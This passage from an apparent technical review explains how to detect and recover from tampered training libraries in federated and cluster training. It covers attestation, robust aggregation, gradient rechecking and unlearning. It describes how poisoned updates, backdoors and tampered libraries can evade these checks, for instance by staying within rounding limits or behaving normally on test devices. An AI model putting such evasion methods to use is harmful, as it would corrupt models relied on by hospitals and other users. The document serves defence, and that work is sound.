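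Zhang and colleagues go further and try to verify what happens during training. Their system, Sentinel, adds code to the training program that reports each function call, return and branch to a recorder in the client's TEE. The recorder also tracks the data, settings, parameters, gradients and loss. At the end of the round it signs the record, the update and the server's nonce. The server accepts the update only if the program followed the expected path and the values changed as expected, for example if only the optimiser changed the parameters.

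Sentinel doesn't have to decide whether an update looks unusual, so a cancer hospital with sound software would pass even if its updates did. The researchers report low overhead in a prototype on Raspberry Pi computers, but they designed Sentinel for a trusted task owner who writes the training program. If hospitals chose their own frameworks, the server would need a separate description of correct behaviour for every version of A and B. Sentinel would also accept a label altered before the program loaded the data.

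### Approved software can still be malicious

A successful attestation identifies the code a machine loaded but does not show that the code is benign. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that attestation provides evidence that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE's design, how current the list of approved software is, and how much one trusts the manufacturer's attestation service.

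Suppose the coordinator of the ten hospitals tests a malicious release of A, notices nothing wrong and replaces the old build's hash on the approved list with the new one's. Every hospital on A that installs the release then passes attestation while sending reversed updates. A hospital that refuses the release fails attestation because its older build is no longer on the list. If the array library in both approved builds is malicious, all ten hospitals can pass attestation while running it.

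The same problem can affect Sentinel. If the task owner uses a tampered library to work out what correct training looks like, the server will treat the tampering as correct.

Measurements taken at startup miss later changes in memory, as does the digest check on a cluster's workers. The client can reduce this risk by refusing to load any code that the hashes don't cover.

A program in a TEE can still leak information through side channels such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of TEEs has known security limitations. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can forge reports for software that never ran, so the server also has to reject processors with revoked keys or outdated firmware.

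## Checking updates for signs of tampering

Because an approved build can be malicious, an operator can also look for tampering in the gradients or local updates that machines send. Most research on this assumes that bad machines are a minority and send values that differ from everyone else's. A tampered library can break both assumptions, so an operator needs checks that compare the library's output with something produced without it.

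### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no weighted sum of updates can tolerate even one bad participant. Robust aggregation rules therefore ignore some of the numbers they receive.

Suppose there are $n$ participants, $f$ of them bad, and participant $i$ sends the value $x_{ip}$ for parameter $p$. The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

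$$\text{median}_p = \operatorname{med}(x_{1p}, x_{2p}, \dots, x_{np})$$

If $n$ is even, it takes the mean of the middle two. The trimmed mean sorts the same values from lowest to highest, drops the $b$ lowest and the $b$ highest, and averages the rest. Writing $x_{(i)p}$ for the $i$-th value in sorted order, this gives

$$\text{trimmed mean}_p = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} x_{(i)p}$$

The operator has to choose $b$ in advance, and it must be at least $f$. The median needs no such guess.

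Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, considers each update as a whole. It gives every participant a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N_i$, and returns the update with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Krum scores each update by its distance to only its nearest neighbours, because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One would send an enormous update that moved the centre of the group far from the honest updates, and the other would send an update at that new centre, which the rule would select.

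| Rule | Condition | Bad participants tolerated, of 10 | Of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None may be bad | 0 | 0 |
| Median | $f < n/2$ | 4 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | $f \le b < n/2$ | 4 | 49 |
| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$ | 3 | 48 |

In the earlier example with four workers and one changed label, the gradients were −1, −1, −1 and 3. Their mean is 0, which stops training, but the median is −1, the correct answer. If the tampered library runs on three workers instead, the gradients are 3, 3, 3 and −1. The median is then 3, and it discards the only honest worker. If all four workers send 3, every rule returns 3 and the server sees no disagreement at all. (Krum promises nothing with four participants, since it needs five to tolerate one bad one.)

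The median and trimmed mean work well against a few machines with tampered labels. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines. Two of them replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$ and then computed their gradients correctly, much as a machine with a tampered data loader would. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the mean, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

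Meeting the limits in the table is necessary but does not guarantee a good model. Yin and colleagues' proof for the median also requires, in practice, at least four machines per parameter, far more than are used to train any neural network. The proofs for all three rules also assume that every honest participant draws its data from the same source, but hospitals draw theirs from different sources.

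### When tampering looks like agreement

When a library is tampered with, the share of bad participants equals the share that installed it. If 60% of clients run the library, an attacker who compromises its release process exceeds every limit in the table. No robust rule fixes this common-mode failure.

*RSA*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), lets each client pull each of the server's parameters up or down by a fixed amount, however extreme the value it sends. Only the number of bad clients then matters, which is a problem when a popular library is compromised, because many clients may be running it.

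Participants tampered with in the same way can also do more damage than their share of the total suggests. Suppose seven honest hospitals send 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 for one parameter, with a mean of 5. Three others run a tampered library that makes each send 1. All the robust rules should tolerate three bad hospitals out of ten, but they give the following results.

| Rule | Result (honest mean: 5) |
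|---|---|
| Mean | 3.8 |
| Median | 3.5 |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 3$ | 3.25 |
| Krum, $f = 3$ | 1 |

The plain mean comes closest. Krum does worst because the three tampered updates are identical to one another and to one honest hospital's update, while the rest are spread out. The value 1 doesn't look suspicious, since an honest hospital sent it too. A server could reject exact duplicates, but the compromised library could avoid this check by adding a little random noise to each copy.

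In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) designed malicious updates that stay close enough to the others to pass such checks. Against the Krum aggregation rule, these updates raised a digit classifier's error rate from 11% to 75%. They assumed that the attacker controls fewer than half the clients, because manipulating the model would otherwise be easy.

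Such attacks usually need the bad clients to coordinate. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that this is impractical, since an attacker with 200,000 phones would have to keep them all in contact without any firewall detecting it. The paper proposes an attack in which the clients never communicate, and names compromised software updates as one way to spread it. Each client trains normally, then adds a preset harmful direction to its update, scaled according to how the global model changes from round to round. The paper reports that this attack got past eight defences. An attacker who tampered with a library could write the same direction into every copy before release, so the clients would be coordinated without exchanging messages.

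### Are large attacks realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to compromise a large share of clients, so they tested small shares. They used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which 25 to 50 took part in each round. They assumed that an attacker could falsify the data on at most 0.1% of clients, or take full control of the updates from at most 0.01%. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy when the server used plain averaging.

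| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives a loss of about five points from false data and two from false updates, which reverses their order.

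With robust rules, the loss was at most about one point at these shares. A much simpler defence, norm-bounding, did about as well. It scales down any update whose overall length exceeds a fixed limit. Norm-bounding also did not reduce accuracy in normal training, whereas Krum, which uses only one client's update per round, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 46.9%.

The main reason for this robustness is that bad clients rarely take part. If 0.01% of clients are bad and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes any. If 30% of phones ran a tampered release, practically every round would include some of them, so these results are little evidence about that case. Norm-bounding would not help much against such a release. If all four workers in the earlier example send 3 and the limit is 1, the server scales each gradient to 1 and the model still moves in the wrong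 direction, only more slowly.

Phones running a compromised release can be the majority in some rounds even if they are a minority overall. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the limits on bad clients apply to each round rather than to the whole population. Suppose 30% of a large population is bad and the server picks ten clients at random. The chance that at least six are bad is 4.7%, and over 100 rounds the chance of at least one such round is 99%. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) observes that in such a round, no rule that sees only that round's updates can reliably tell honest clients from bad ones. Picking 1,000 clients per round instead of ten makes a bad majority extremely unlikely, so large rounds are an easy protection, but they don't help if the release is on 60% of phones.

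Researchers still mostly assume that attacks are small. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that many published attacks became unstable or lost much of their effect under practical conditions. They illustrate how demanding the usual assumptions are with an example of 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. An attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four bad clients take part in a round. They consider this far-fetched, which is true if the attacker has to break into each client separately. But 71 clients could easily be running the same release of PyTorch, and a compromised release could affect them all.

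*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) looks for signs of tampering in how updates compress. It requires an honest majority, because a dishonest one would set the server's baseline for normal behaviour. It also explicitly excludes attacks on the compression library, which the server and all clients share. No published experiment appears to have tested these assumptions directly by running one tampered library on most of a federation's clients.

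### When nobody can see the individual updates

Robust rules need to see each participant's update. In many systems, nobody does.

Secure aggregation hides updates on purpose. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 1, 1 and −1. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third share 4, and the second and third share 2. They send

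$$1+7+4 = 12, \qquad 1-7+2 = -4, \qquad -1-4-2 = -7$$

The sum is 1, which is correct because the secret numbers cancel out. The median of the values the server receives is −4, which is meaningless. The server can't detect that the third hospital's update differed from the other two.

Operators have to choose between hiding updates and inspecting them, unless they use more complicated cryptography. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list nine industry platforms. Four offer secure aggregation, two offer a robust aggregation rule, and only IBM's offers both.

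*ByzSFL* (2025) combines the two with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Each client calculates how much weight its own update should get and proves that it followed the rules. A client can still send any update it likes, though according to the paper a bad one should get a much lower weight. The proof covers the weight calculation but not the training, so it wouldn't expose a tampered training library. The scheme also splits the work between two servers, which could reveal the clients' updates if they colluded.

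In a cluster, ordinary averaging hides the individual gradients as a side effect. The workers often form a ring, in which each adds its own numbers to a partial sum and passes it on. They all end up with the mean, but no machine ever holds all the separate gradients. Collecting them would take a lot of bandwidth. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, one gradient takes 4 GB, so a machine collecting them from 64 workers would receive about 256 GB at every step. In a ring, each worker sends about 8 GB.

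To keep the overhead manageable, an operator can save each worker's gradients only at occasional steps, before averaging them. This might expose one faulty or hacked worker, but it won't expose a tampered library in an image that all 64 workers share, because their gradients will all be wrong in the same way.

### Testing updates on trusted data

A server that has some data of its own can test whether an update improves the model, regardless of what most clients send. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes a trusted server that scores each update with its own loss function and uses only the updates that score best. The method needs only one honest client per round.

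In the example with gradients of 3, 3, 3 and −1, the model starts at $w = 1$ with a loss of 0.5 on the correct label. Applying the gradient of 3 moves $w$ to −0.5 and raises the loss to 3.125. Applying −1 moves $w$ to 1.5 and lowers the loss to 0.125, so the server picks the honest worker's gradient even though the other three workers sent 3. If all four send 3, the server can detect that every option raises the loss and stop the run.

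This test works only if the server's software is sound. If the server loads its test example with the same tampered library, the label becomes −2. The wrong gradient then gives a loss of 1.125 and the right one gives 6.125, so the server picks the wrong gradient. The test should run on separately built software, and its examples should reach that software without passing through the suspect loader.

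Testing updates on a validation set has trouble catching subtler attacks. Fang and colleagues tried removing the local models that raised the validation loss most. This stopped attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not those designed for Krum. A backdoor could pass even more easily, since the model behaves normally on any test example without the trigger.

Not all researchers agree that a server should have such data. Mouri and colleagues say that it violates a basic principle of federated learning, which is to keep clients' data off the server. Public or purchased data would avoid that objection, but it may not resemble the hospitals' data.

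### Comparing software groups

A server with a record of which software each client runs can compare software groups instead of individual clients. In the earlier example, six of the ten hospitals use framework A and four use framework B. If a tampered release of A reverses its users' updates, the average for A will be −1 and the average for B will be 1. This difference alone doesn't show which group is right, but it is a good reason to pause.

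This kind of comparison can work with secure aggregation. The server adds up each group's updates separately, so it obtains only the two group totals, not any hospital's individual update. But each group needs enough members. In a group of two, either hospital could subtract its own update from the total to find the other's.

*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that divides clients into separate pools, each of which averages its own updates into a candidate model. The system then tests the candidates on a public validation set and, in the basic version, keeps the most accurate. The design doesn't group clients by software, so a popular library would probably have users in every pool. Grouping clients by the software they run would confine a compromised release to its own pool.

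#### Giving each group one vote

The server could also take the median of the group averages. Suppose 60% of clients use library A, 25% use B and 15% use C, and a bad release of A makes its clients send −1 instead of 1. The median over clients is −1, but the median over the three group averages is 1, because library A accounts for only one of the three values.

Grouping machines by the software they run matters. Chen, Su and Xu's robust rule from 2017 also averages updates within groups of machines before combining the results, but it does not group the machines by software. Yin and colleagues note that the 2017 method fails if every group contains a single bad machine.

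Voting by group has drawbacks too. A hospital in a small group gets more influence than one in a large group, so the model may suit the small group's patients better. The coordinator also has to keep the list of groups fixed, or an attacker could register several supposedly different libraries to get more votes. With only two groups, there is no majority when they disagree.

#### Separating software from data

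Hospitals that use different software may also have different patients. If most hospitals using software A are cancer centres, their updates will differ from those of hospitals using software B even without tampering.

If six of ten hospitals use framework A and four use framework B, all six on A might send updates with lower values than all four on B. There are 210 ways to choose six hospitals out of ten, so the chance of this split would be 1 in 210, or about 0.5%, if framework choice had nothing to do with the updates. The split is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could come from either bad software or differences between the hospitals' patients.

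It also applies only to one measurement chosen in advance. In a model with a million parameters, nearly 4,800 parameters would show this pattern by chance. A better choice is a summary such as the size of the update to each layer. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* suggests monitoring these sizes because its own attack might leave traces in them.

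Upgrade dates provide stronger evidence. The six hospitals on A install a new release at different times, and their patients are unlikely to change on those same days. If each hospital's updates shift when it upgrades, while updates from the hospitals on B stay the same, the release is almost certainly responsible. A release that hasn't been tampered with can also shift the updates, for example by changing a default setting, so someone still has to find out what in the release caused the shift.

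The coordinator can remove differences in data by sending every hospital the same small set of public examples and the same starting parameters. Each hospital trains on them and returns the result. Untampered installations of A and B should give nearly the same result if they use the same settings and batch order. A malicious library might detect the test and behave normally, so the examples should look like an ordinary job and change each time.

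The coordinator can look for tampering in a package that both frameworks use, such as the array library, by repeating these comparisons with the hospitals grouped by their version of that package. This helps only if some hospitals run a clean version.

### Recomputing sampled steps

A cluster operator has the training data and can therefore check a gradient by recomputing it with different software. Nobody does this for every step because, as Blanchard and colleagues explain, there would be no point in dividing up the work if every machine repeated every calculation. Rechecking a random sample of steps takes far less computation.

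At every step, the run records which examples were in the batch, the random seed and the gradient that each worker sent. Recomputing those gradients also requires the parameters from before the step, which the operator can save or reconstruct from a recent checkpoint. A separate machine picks some steps at random, reads the original examples from storage, recomputes the gradients and compares them with the recorded ones.

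Three precautions matter here:

- The checking machine should choose a step only after the workers have committed to their gradients. A library that knew which steps would be checked could behave well on those.
- Its software should come from a separate build with as few shared packages as possible, and that includes the data loader. Otherwise both machines may load the same wrong label and agree on the same wrong gradient.
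- It should check the order of the batches as well as the gradients. In the data-ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, every gradient was correct for its batch. The operator can choose the shuffling seed and confirm that the recorded order follows from it.

Suppose the library alters a random share $a$ of steps, and the operator independently rechecks a random share $c$. The chance of catching at least one altered step in $T$ steps is

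$$1-(1-ac)^T$$

With $a = c = 1\%$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this is $1-0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. Rechecking 3% of steps raises it to 95%.

The chance of detection depends heavily on how often the library interferes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggested that an attacker could alter only a tenth of the batches to save time. In a run of 10,000 steps, rechecking 1% of the steps would almost certainly catch this. If the attacker also waits until the last 1,000 steps, the chance falls to 63%. An attacker who needs only ten altered steps in the whole run would escape about 90% of the time.

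These figures assume that the operator notices any tampering in a step it rechecks. If only one of 64 workers is compromised and the operator recomputes only one worker's gradient in each rechecked step, the 63% falls to about 1.6%. Recomputing all 64 gradients restores it and adds about 1% to the run's computation. A library that tampers on every worker at once can evade comparisons between workers, but it is easier to catch by recomputing gradients because checking any one worker will reveal it.

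### Rounding differences between honest machines

Two sound machines rarely produce exactly the same gradient, because computers round numbers as they add them. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, as the 1 is too small to register. So

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

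Computing a gradient involves an enormous number of additions, and their order varies between libraries and graphics processors, and sometimes between two runs on the same processor. Many training runs use 16-bit numbers for speed, which makes the resulting rounding differences larger.

The operator therefore can't compare hashes of gradients and has to decide how much disagreement to allow. A common measure is the relative difference between the recorded gradient $g$ and the recomputed one $g'$:

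$$r = \frac{\lVert g - g' \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The operator can set the limit by running a few hundred batches on trusted versions of both sets of software and measuring how large $r$ normally gets. The comparison should cover single steps from identical parameters, because small differences grow as training continues and even two untampered runs can end with noticeably different models.

An attacker could try to stay within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the library adds a shift of that size to every gradient, always in the same direction. Over 10,000 steps with gradients of similar size, the shifts add up to ten times the size of one gradient, less whatever later steps correct. Rounding errors of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, adding up to about a tenth of one gradient.

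The operator can catch the attacker by averaging $g - g'$ over 100 rechecks, which should shrink random rounding errors to about a tenth of their usual size but leave a steady shift unchanged. Some uncompromised libraries also round consistently in one direction, so the operator should compare this average with the same figure from the trusted test batches.

### Rechecking in a federation

A federation's server can't recompute a local update because it doesn't have the client's data. Some distributed training methods cope with bad machines by giving the same examples to several of them, but Li and colleagues note that moving data like this is hard in federated learning. It would also defeat the purpose for hospitals, which use federated learning to avoid sharing patient data.

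The hospital can do the recheck itself. It keeps the parameters it received, its batch order and the update it sent. Occasionally it repeats a round on a second machine with separately built software and compares the new update with the one it sent. It has to share only the result of that comparison. Rounding differences can grow over the hundreds of steps a round may contain, so the hospital should also save the parameters at a few points during the round and recheck single steps between them.

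The server should choose which rounds to recheck and announce them only after the updates arrive. It still has to trust the hospital's report. That is reasonable if the hospital is honest and its library has been tampered with, provided the report comes from the second machine and the library can't reach that machine. A phone has no second machine, and its owner is unlikely to want it to train twice. The vendor can instead run the released app on test devices with known data and recompute those updates, although a library that recognises a test device could still behave normally there.

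## Recovering after a compromised release

Once an operator learns that a library on some training machines is malicious, the operator has to stop those machines, preserve evidence, replace credentials, rebuild the machines and decide what to do with the model. The model comes last because a machine that rejoins training while still infected could corrupt a repaired model.

### Stopping the machines and preserving evidence

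The operator first pauses the run and disconnects the affected machines from the network, but leaves them switched on to preserve the contents of their memory, because the disk may hold little evidence. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the credential stealer that attackers hid in Trivy's GitHub components deleted its temporary files and then let the normal scan run.

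Investigators may not be able to tell what ran from a copy of the malicious package alone. On developers' machines, the malicious Trivy program installed a script that regularly checked an internet address for more code. On 20 March the address pointed to a joke video, but by 22 March it was supplying a malicious script. Two machines with the same package could therefore have run different code, and investigators would need memory, disk copies and network logs to find out what each one ran.

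OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the official advisory on the malicious releases, tells users to delete them, replace credentials, rebuild affected systems and review logs. Before deleting anything, an operator should copy the disk and examine the copy on another machine, because starting Python on the original machine could run the malware again, as it would have with LiteLLM 1.82.8. The advisory doesn't mention models trained with the malicious releases, but the operator should keep them and every checkpoint.

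### Replacing all credentials together

Copying disks can take hours, and replacing credentials shouldn't wait for it. The attackers moved from LiteLLM to Telnyx in three days. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) quotes an Endor Labs researcher who thinks they most likely found Telnyx's publishing token among the credentials stolen through LiteLLM.

An operator should revoke all old credentials before issuing new ones, as Aqua's incomplete replacement of credentials after the first Trivy breach shows. The replacement took a few days, according to OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), so an attacker with one working token had time to collect the new credentials. Aqua contained the attack of 19 March in about three hours, but the attacker returned on 22 March, published malicious Docker images and made internal Aqua repositories public.

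Suppose an attacker holds two tokens, A and B, and either one gives access to the store where the operator keeps its secrets. On Monday the operator replaces A, and the attacker uses B to read the new A. On Tuesday the operator replaces B, and the attacker uses the new A to read the new B. The operator has replaced both tokens, but the attacker still has access. Revoking both tokens before creating either replacement would have prevented this.

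The operator should replace every secret that an affected machine could read, including cloud keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and the private keys for encrypted connections. In a federation, this also includes the credential that each affected client uses to connect to the server. Revoking all the old credentials at once interrupts every service that uses them, but this is less disruptive if training has already paused. Only rebuilt machines should receive the new credentials.

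### Rebuilding before repairing the model

Uninstalling the package or restarting its container can leave malware behind. The Telnyx malware, like the LiteLLM malware before it, tried to use privileged pods to install itself on every host in a Kubernetes cluster. The operator therefore has to erase an affected host's disk, reinstall the operating system and start a clean, approved build. Help Net Security reports that Sonatype gave similar advice after the LiteLLM attack.

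Every affected client should finish this work before the federation repairs the model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Liu and Ma, 2025) describes an attack in which malicious clients send specially designed updates during the repair to keep the model poisoned. A hospital that still had the bad release could unknowingly send harmful updates during the repair.

### Records that make recovery possible

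| Record | What the operator can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Image hash and package list of each participant in each round | Which clients ran the bad release, and when |
| Each update the server accepted, with its sender | What the affected clients contributed to the model |
| Dated checkpoints with hashes | Which saved models predate the release, and whether anyone has altered them |

An operator without enough storage to keep every model update can still keep the software records, which are much smaller. With 100 clients and 90 rounds, a 32-byte hash of each client's package list comes to 288 kilobytes, plus one copy of each different list. Storing every update for a model with 10 million parameters would take about 360 gigabytes.

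These records should go to storage where training machines can add entries but not change existing ones. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen storage key could replace an old checkpoint and its hash long after the compromised release was removed.

With secure aggregation, the server has no individual updates to keep. It can still save software records and checkpoints, so it can restore an earlier model but can't remove particular clients' contributions. A federation that adds up updates separately for each software group could also keep the group totals.

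### A bad release in rounds 43 to 51

Suppose a federation of 100 clients saves a checkpoint every 10 rounds. After round 90, its operators discover that a library release was malicious. According to its records, 20 clients ran the release in rounds 43 to 51 and then moved to a clean one.

A good score on ordinary tests doesn't rule out a backdoor, so it isn't enough reason for the federation to keep the model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, trained a digit classifier with a backdoor that worked on 99.8% of images containing the trigger. The classifier was also 97.8% accurate on normal images, the same as a model retrained without the malicious clients. The 39 clean rounds that followed can't be relied on to have removed a backdoor either. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified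 Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that attackers can plant one in a few rounds and that it can persist for many more.

A proper test for a backdoor needs the trigger. The preserved malicious package might reveal it, since code that plants a backdoor has to add the trigger. However, the package could contain a second trigger that nobody noticed, or could have downloaded one while it ran.

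#### Returning to a clean checkpoint

The last clean checkpoint is from round 40, because the round 50 checkpoint already includes eight bad rounds. Rounds 41 and 42 were clean, but the federation has no checkpoint from immediately after them, so it has to repeat all 50 rounds from 41 to 90. The 20 affected clients can rejoin once they have rebuilt their machines, so the model still learns from everyone's data.

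The bad release produced only 180 updates (20 clients in nine rounds), but replacing them takes 5,000 new ones. More frequent checkpoints would barely help, because even with one after every round, the federation would have to repeat 48 rounds. Discovering the release earlier would help far more. If the federation had discovered it after round 60, only 20 rounds would need repeating.

Retraining from scratch would take all 90 rounds. That is worth doing if the federation can't trust any of its checkpoints, for example because their hashes don't match.

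#### Removing the affected clients' influence

Federated unlearning is meant to avoid most of this work by removing particular clients' contributions from a trained model. Subtracting the bad updates isn't enough, because every later update started from a model that those updates had already changed.

In the earlier one-parameter model, the correct weight is 2, training starts at 1, and each honest round moves the weight halfway to 2. Suppose a compromised release makes the first round end at 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the next two rounds are honest.

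| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Attack in round 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.625 |
| Honest updates replayed without the bad one | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.625 |

Replaying the honest updates overshoots because the updates in rounds 2 and 3 partly corrected the damage from round 1. The result is further from 2 than the damaged model is.

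Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, correct the stored updates for this difference. Suppose a client originally computed the gradient $\bar g$ on the old model $\bar w$. The server estimates the gradient that the client would compute on the recovered model $\hat w$:

$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w)$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. In the example $H = 1$. In round 2 the stored gradient was −1.5 at a weight of 0.5, and the recovered model is at 1.5, so the estimate is $-1.5 + (1.5 - 0.5) = -0.5$. This is exactly what an honest client would have computed, and it moves the weight to 1.75. For a neural network, the server can only approximate the effect of $H$.

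To limit the errors, FedRecover asks the remaining clients for real updates in the first $T_w$ rounds, the last $T_f$ rounds and every $T_c$-th round in between. In a run of $T$ rounds, each client therefore takes part in about

$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} \right\rfloor$$

rounds. It also takes part in any round where its estimated update looks unusually large. Cao and colleagues used 20, 5 and 10 for the three settings in runs of 1,000 or 2,000 rounds. In one test, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor that always worked. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1% and left a test error of 7%, the same as retraining, with 88% less work for the clients on average.

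The saving is smaller in a short run. With 90 rounds, the formula gives $20 + 5 + 6 = 31$ rounds for each of the 80 unaffected clients, or 2,480 updates. That is about half as many as going back to round 40 would need, but the model would lose everything it had learned from the other 20 clients, including their honest updates before round 43 and after round 51. That could be a serious loss if those clients were the only hospitals with data on a rare disease.

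FedRecover can also take longer overall, because the server must calculate all the estimates. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods, including their own, FAUN, on handwritten digits. The original training ran for 200 rounds with 20 clients, six of them malicious. FedEraser and Crab (from Jiang and colleagues) collect new updates from clients, then rescale them to the size of the stored ones. The table gives accuracy after an attack meant to damage the whole model, then the results after a backdoor attack.

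| Method | Accuracy after general attack (%) | Accuracy after backdoor attack (%) | Backdoor success (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.8 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 406 |
| FAUN | 96.3 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 124 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 91.8 | 1.1 | 490 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 93.7 | 0.8 | 338–376 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 90.4 | 0.5 | 744–790 |

FedRecover is also much less accurate than retraining in this test, unlike in its own paper. This may be because clients here went through their data five times per round, whereas those in the original tests normally processed one batch. A longer round is probably harder to estimate from a single stored update.

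FAUN was much faster than retraining mainly because it ran for 50 rounds instead of 200. At the retraining speed in this test, 50 ordinary rounds would take about 102 seconds, so a federation with a clean checkpoint from 50 rounds earlier could recover just as quickly by repeating those rounds from it.

FAUN would also have trouble with a compromised release that was no longer in use. It averages each malicious client's last 10 updates, adjusts the average to do as much harm as possible on a small clean dataset, and subtracts the result from the model. In the 90-round example, the last 10 updates come from rounds 81 to 90, when the 20 clients were running clean software, so FAUN would subtract honest updates. The federation would have to give it the stored updates from rounds 43 to 51 instead, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. *FedUP* (2025), which can remove several clients at once,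 needs only the models from the last round before the repair, but those would also come from clean software.

These methods depend on having unaffected clients. If all 100 clients had run the release, or all the workers in a cluster had loaded it from the same image, no unaffected clients or workers would remain. Going back to round 40 would still take 50 rounds. With a trustworthy checkpoint that recent, going back is the better choice in this example, even with only 20 clients affected.

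### When nobody knows the start date

Without software records, the federation might know that the release is bad but not when clients began running it. Cao and colleagues say this uncertainty can prevent a server from going back to a clean model. The federation can still use outside evidence to narrow the range of possible start dates.

| What the federation knows | Checkpoint to use | Rounds to repeat |
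|---|---|---|
| The release first ran in round 43 | Round 40 | 50 |
| It can't have run before round 28 | Round 20 | 70 |
| Nothing about when it started | None | 90 |

The package index's upload time can give the earliest possible start of exposure. Dates in a project's commit history are less reliable. In the Trivy attack, the attacker copied the authors, dates and messages of old commits onto the malicious ones, so some appeared several years old.

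If investigators know a backdoor's trigger, they can also test each checkpoint with it. In the example, the checkpoint from round 50 might respond to the trigger while the one from round 40 doesn't. But a backdoor can take several rounds to become noticeable, so a checkpoint that doesn't respond isn't necessarily clean.

Crab picks the latest stored checkpoint at which the malicious clients' total influence on the model was still below a set fraction of the other clients' influence. In one test, raising that fraction from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the recovered model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 80.5%, but at 0.9 accuracy fell noticeably and became unstable. Crab needs a list of the malicious clients and some of their stored updates, so it can't work when secure aggregation hides those updates. The checkpoint it picks can still include some malicious influence, which is risky if the attacker was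 planting a backdoor.

When the evidence is uncertain, going back one checkpoint further is often worthwhile. Suppose the federation thinks that the release started in round 43, but there is a probability $p$ that it started between rounds 31 and 40. Restarting from round 40 means repeating 50 rounds, plus another 60 from round 30 if the federation later finds that round 40 was too late. The expected total is $50 + 60p$ rounds, compared with 60 for going straight back to round 30, so the earlier checkpoint means fewer repeated rounds on average if $p$ is more than one in six. This assumes that the federation would eventually discover its mistake. If it might not, the earlier checkpoint is worth using at a lower probability too, because restarting from round 40 could leave a backdoor in the finished model.
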